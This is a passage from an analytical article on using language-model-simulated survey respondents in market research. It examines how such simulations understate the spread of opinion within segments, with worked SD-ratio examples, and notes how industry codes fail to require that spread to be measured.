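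This is the best evidence that simulated subgroups can save money, and it comes from leading models. But 163 is an average, and the errors behind such averages are uneven. On an older set of 961 questions about whole populations, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Comparing its answers with another model's would not identify those questions, because when the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

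The score also doesn't isolate lost variety. Bang and colleagues advise continuing to use human samples for single high-stakes questions, for populations that are under-represented online, and for analyses of how people's answers to different questions are related.

### Uses that seem to need no spread

Some tasks require a realistic range of opinion, at least in part, even though defenders of simulated respondents can count them among the many that don't.

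**Ranking concepts.** If a company wants the product with the highest average rating, the spread is irrelevant, and Maier and colleagues' simulated consumers ranked products well. The spread matters if the company wants the product with the most enthusiasts. Suppose product A has a mean rating of 50 and an SD of 30, and product B has a mean of 55 and an SD of 15. More people rate A above 80 (16 percent, against 5 percent for B) because its ratings vary more. If a simulation gives both products the right mean but an SD of 10, B appears to have more enthusiasts (0.6 percent, against 0.1 percent for A). Halving both SDs would preserve the correct ranking, but models do not shrink every spread equally. In the Baltimore study by Bafna and colleagues, the model predicted poorly which questions would divide people.

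**Pretesting a questionnaire.** A model can point out a double negative or a missing answer option without simulating anyone's opinion. But a pretest should also find questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, since those tell the researcher little. If the simulated respondents are uniform, a good question could look like one of these. Many "don't know" answers can also mean that people didn't understand the question or have no opinion on it. In Morris's test, 29 percent of real respondents said "don't know" to a question about zoning laws, but none of the simulated ones did.

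**Testing software.** Morris accepts using invented answers to find bugs before real answers arrive. These answers need to vary widely, but they don't need to be realistic. If a survey shows a follow-up question only to people who answer 1, and no simulated person answers 1, nobody will notice if the follow-up is broken. Random answers would test the program better and cost nothing.

**Testing advertisements and messages.** *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025), from the Market Research Society (MRS), a British professional body, calls advertisement testing a strong use of synthetic data, but only alongside feedback from real consumers. For product development, it warns that synthetic data "may not fully capture real-world variability", so products may miss problems important to customers. *Synthetic customers earn their stripes*, from the consultancy Bain, reports that US Bank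 used synthetic audiences to test messages and to understand how wealthy households and other segments think about money. Synthetic responses need little spread to show which message gets the best average reaction, but understanding how a segment thinks includes knowing where its members disagree.

Morris and Leff accept simulated answers for pilot tests on well-known political topics if subgroup results are not critical, a condition that most work on segments does not meet.

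### Adding artificial people to a small segment

Some suppliers sell "boosting", which adds artificial respondents to a real sample that is too small. They often use statistical methods other than language models, so the evidence on personas does not directly apply to boosting. Research Live's *Synthetic data ‘lacks logical consistency’, finds Strat7 study* describes a test in which Strat7, a research company, withheld real answers from two suppliers and compared them with the artificial ones. Simple totals such as brand awareness matched reasonably well, but the artificial answers clustered near the middle of the scale, and sorting people into segments gave inconsistent results.

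Strat7 recommended that artificial respondents make up no more than 5 percent of a sample, and only to boost under-represented demographic groups. That limit protects the overall results better than it protects the results for the boosted group. For example, if a survey of 1,000 people includes 50 members of a minority and researchers add 50 artificial members, the artificial members make up less than 5 percent of the sample but half of the minority. If their mean is right but their SD is half the real one, the minority's SD falls by 21 percent, while the SD of the whole sample hardly changes.

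Buyers also need to know which variance a supplier means. Insight Platforms' *The Variance-Bias Trade-off in Synthetic Data Boosting* presents lower variance within small segments as a benefit because estimates change less from one survey to the next. This is the variance of an estimate, which can fall whether the range of opinion among a segment's members stays the same or shrinks.

### What industry guidance asks of suppliers

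The questions for suppliers in the main industry documents cover accuracy and bias in general, but not variety within segments. ESOMAR's *20 questions to help buyers of AI-based services* (2025), from an international association of market researchers, includes questions on how a supplier validates its output, how it handles "unreliable, skewed or biased results", and what its models' limitations are. A supplier could answer all of these by showing that its averages are correct. None of the twenty questions is about whether simulated members of a segment disagree with each other as much as real members do.

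The industry's international code, which is mandatory for ESOMAR's members, is stricter about disclosure. ICC/Esomar (2025) requires researchers to reflect the target group as accurately as possible, state known or suspected biases, and tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas. It also allows clients to arrange independent checks of data quality. A supplier that knew its segments were too uniform would therefore seem obliged to say so. But the code does not require anyone to measure the spread within segments, so a supplier that had not measured it would have nothing to disclose.

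American guidance is similar. In *Code in Action*, Courtright explains that under the Insights Association's code, researchers should not present synthetic participants' answers as equivalent to human ones "without appropriate validation". The guidance doesn't define that validation. A comment in Research Live's *MRS Delphi Group releases synthetic data report* comes closest to describing the problem, warning of "normative results which can flatten diverse groups", but it doesn't provide a test for this. MRS wrote in 2025 that there were no widely accepted benchmarks for the accuracy of synthetic data.

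For each segment, a buyer can ask for the simulated and human standard deviations on questions like those in the planned survey, and for the number of real people behind each figure.

### Whether any SD ratio is good enough

None of these codes sets a minimum SD ratio, and no study discussed so far has justified one. Strat7's 5 percent limit concerns the number of artificial respondents, not their spread. A single minimum would be hard to defend anyway, because the same ratio does very different amounts of harm. With the right mean of 50 and a human SD of 25, the results are:

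| SD ratio | Share above 60 | Share above 80 | Planned sample / sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 32.8% | 9.1% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 64% |
| 0.65 | 26.9% | 3.2% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 0.8% | 25% |

A threshold for the SD ratio makes more sense when it is set for one decision at a time. Suppose the company will launch its product if at least 5 percent of the segment are enthusiasts. The true share is 11.5 percent, so the company should launch, and it will if the SD ratio is above 0.73. If the company requires 10 percent, the ratio has to be above 0.94. If it requires 15 percent, it should not launch, and any ratio below 1 leads to the right decision.

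The ratio is also hard to measure precisely. With only 50 real members, the earlier interval of 0.53 to 0.80 is too wide to show whether the true ratio is above 0.73. The company is running the simulation because it has no human answers to the new question, so it has to use a ratio from earlier questions and assume that the model flattens answers to the new question by about the same amount.
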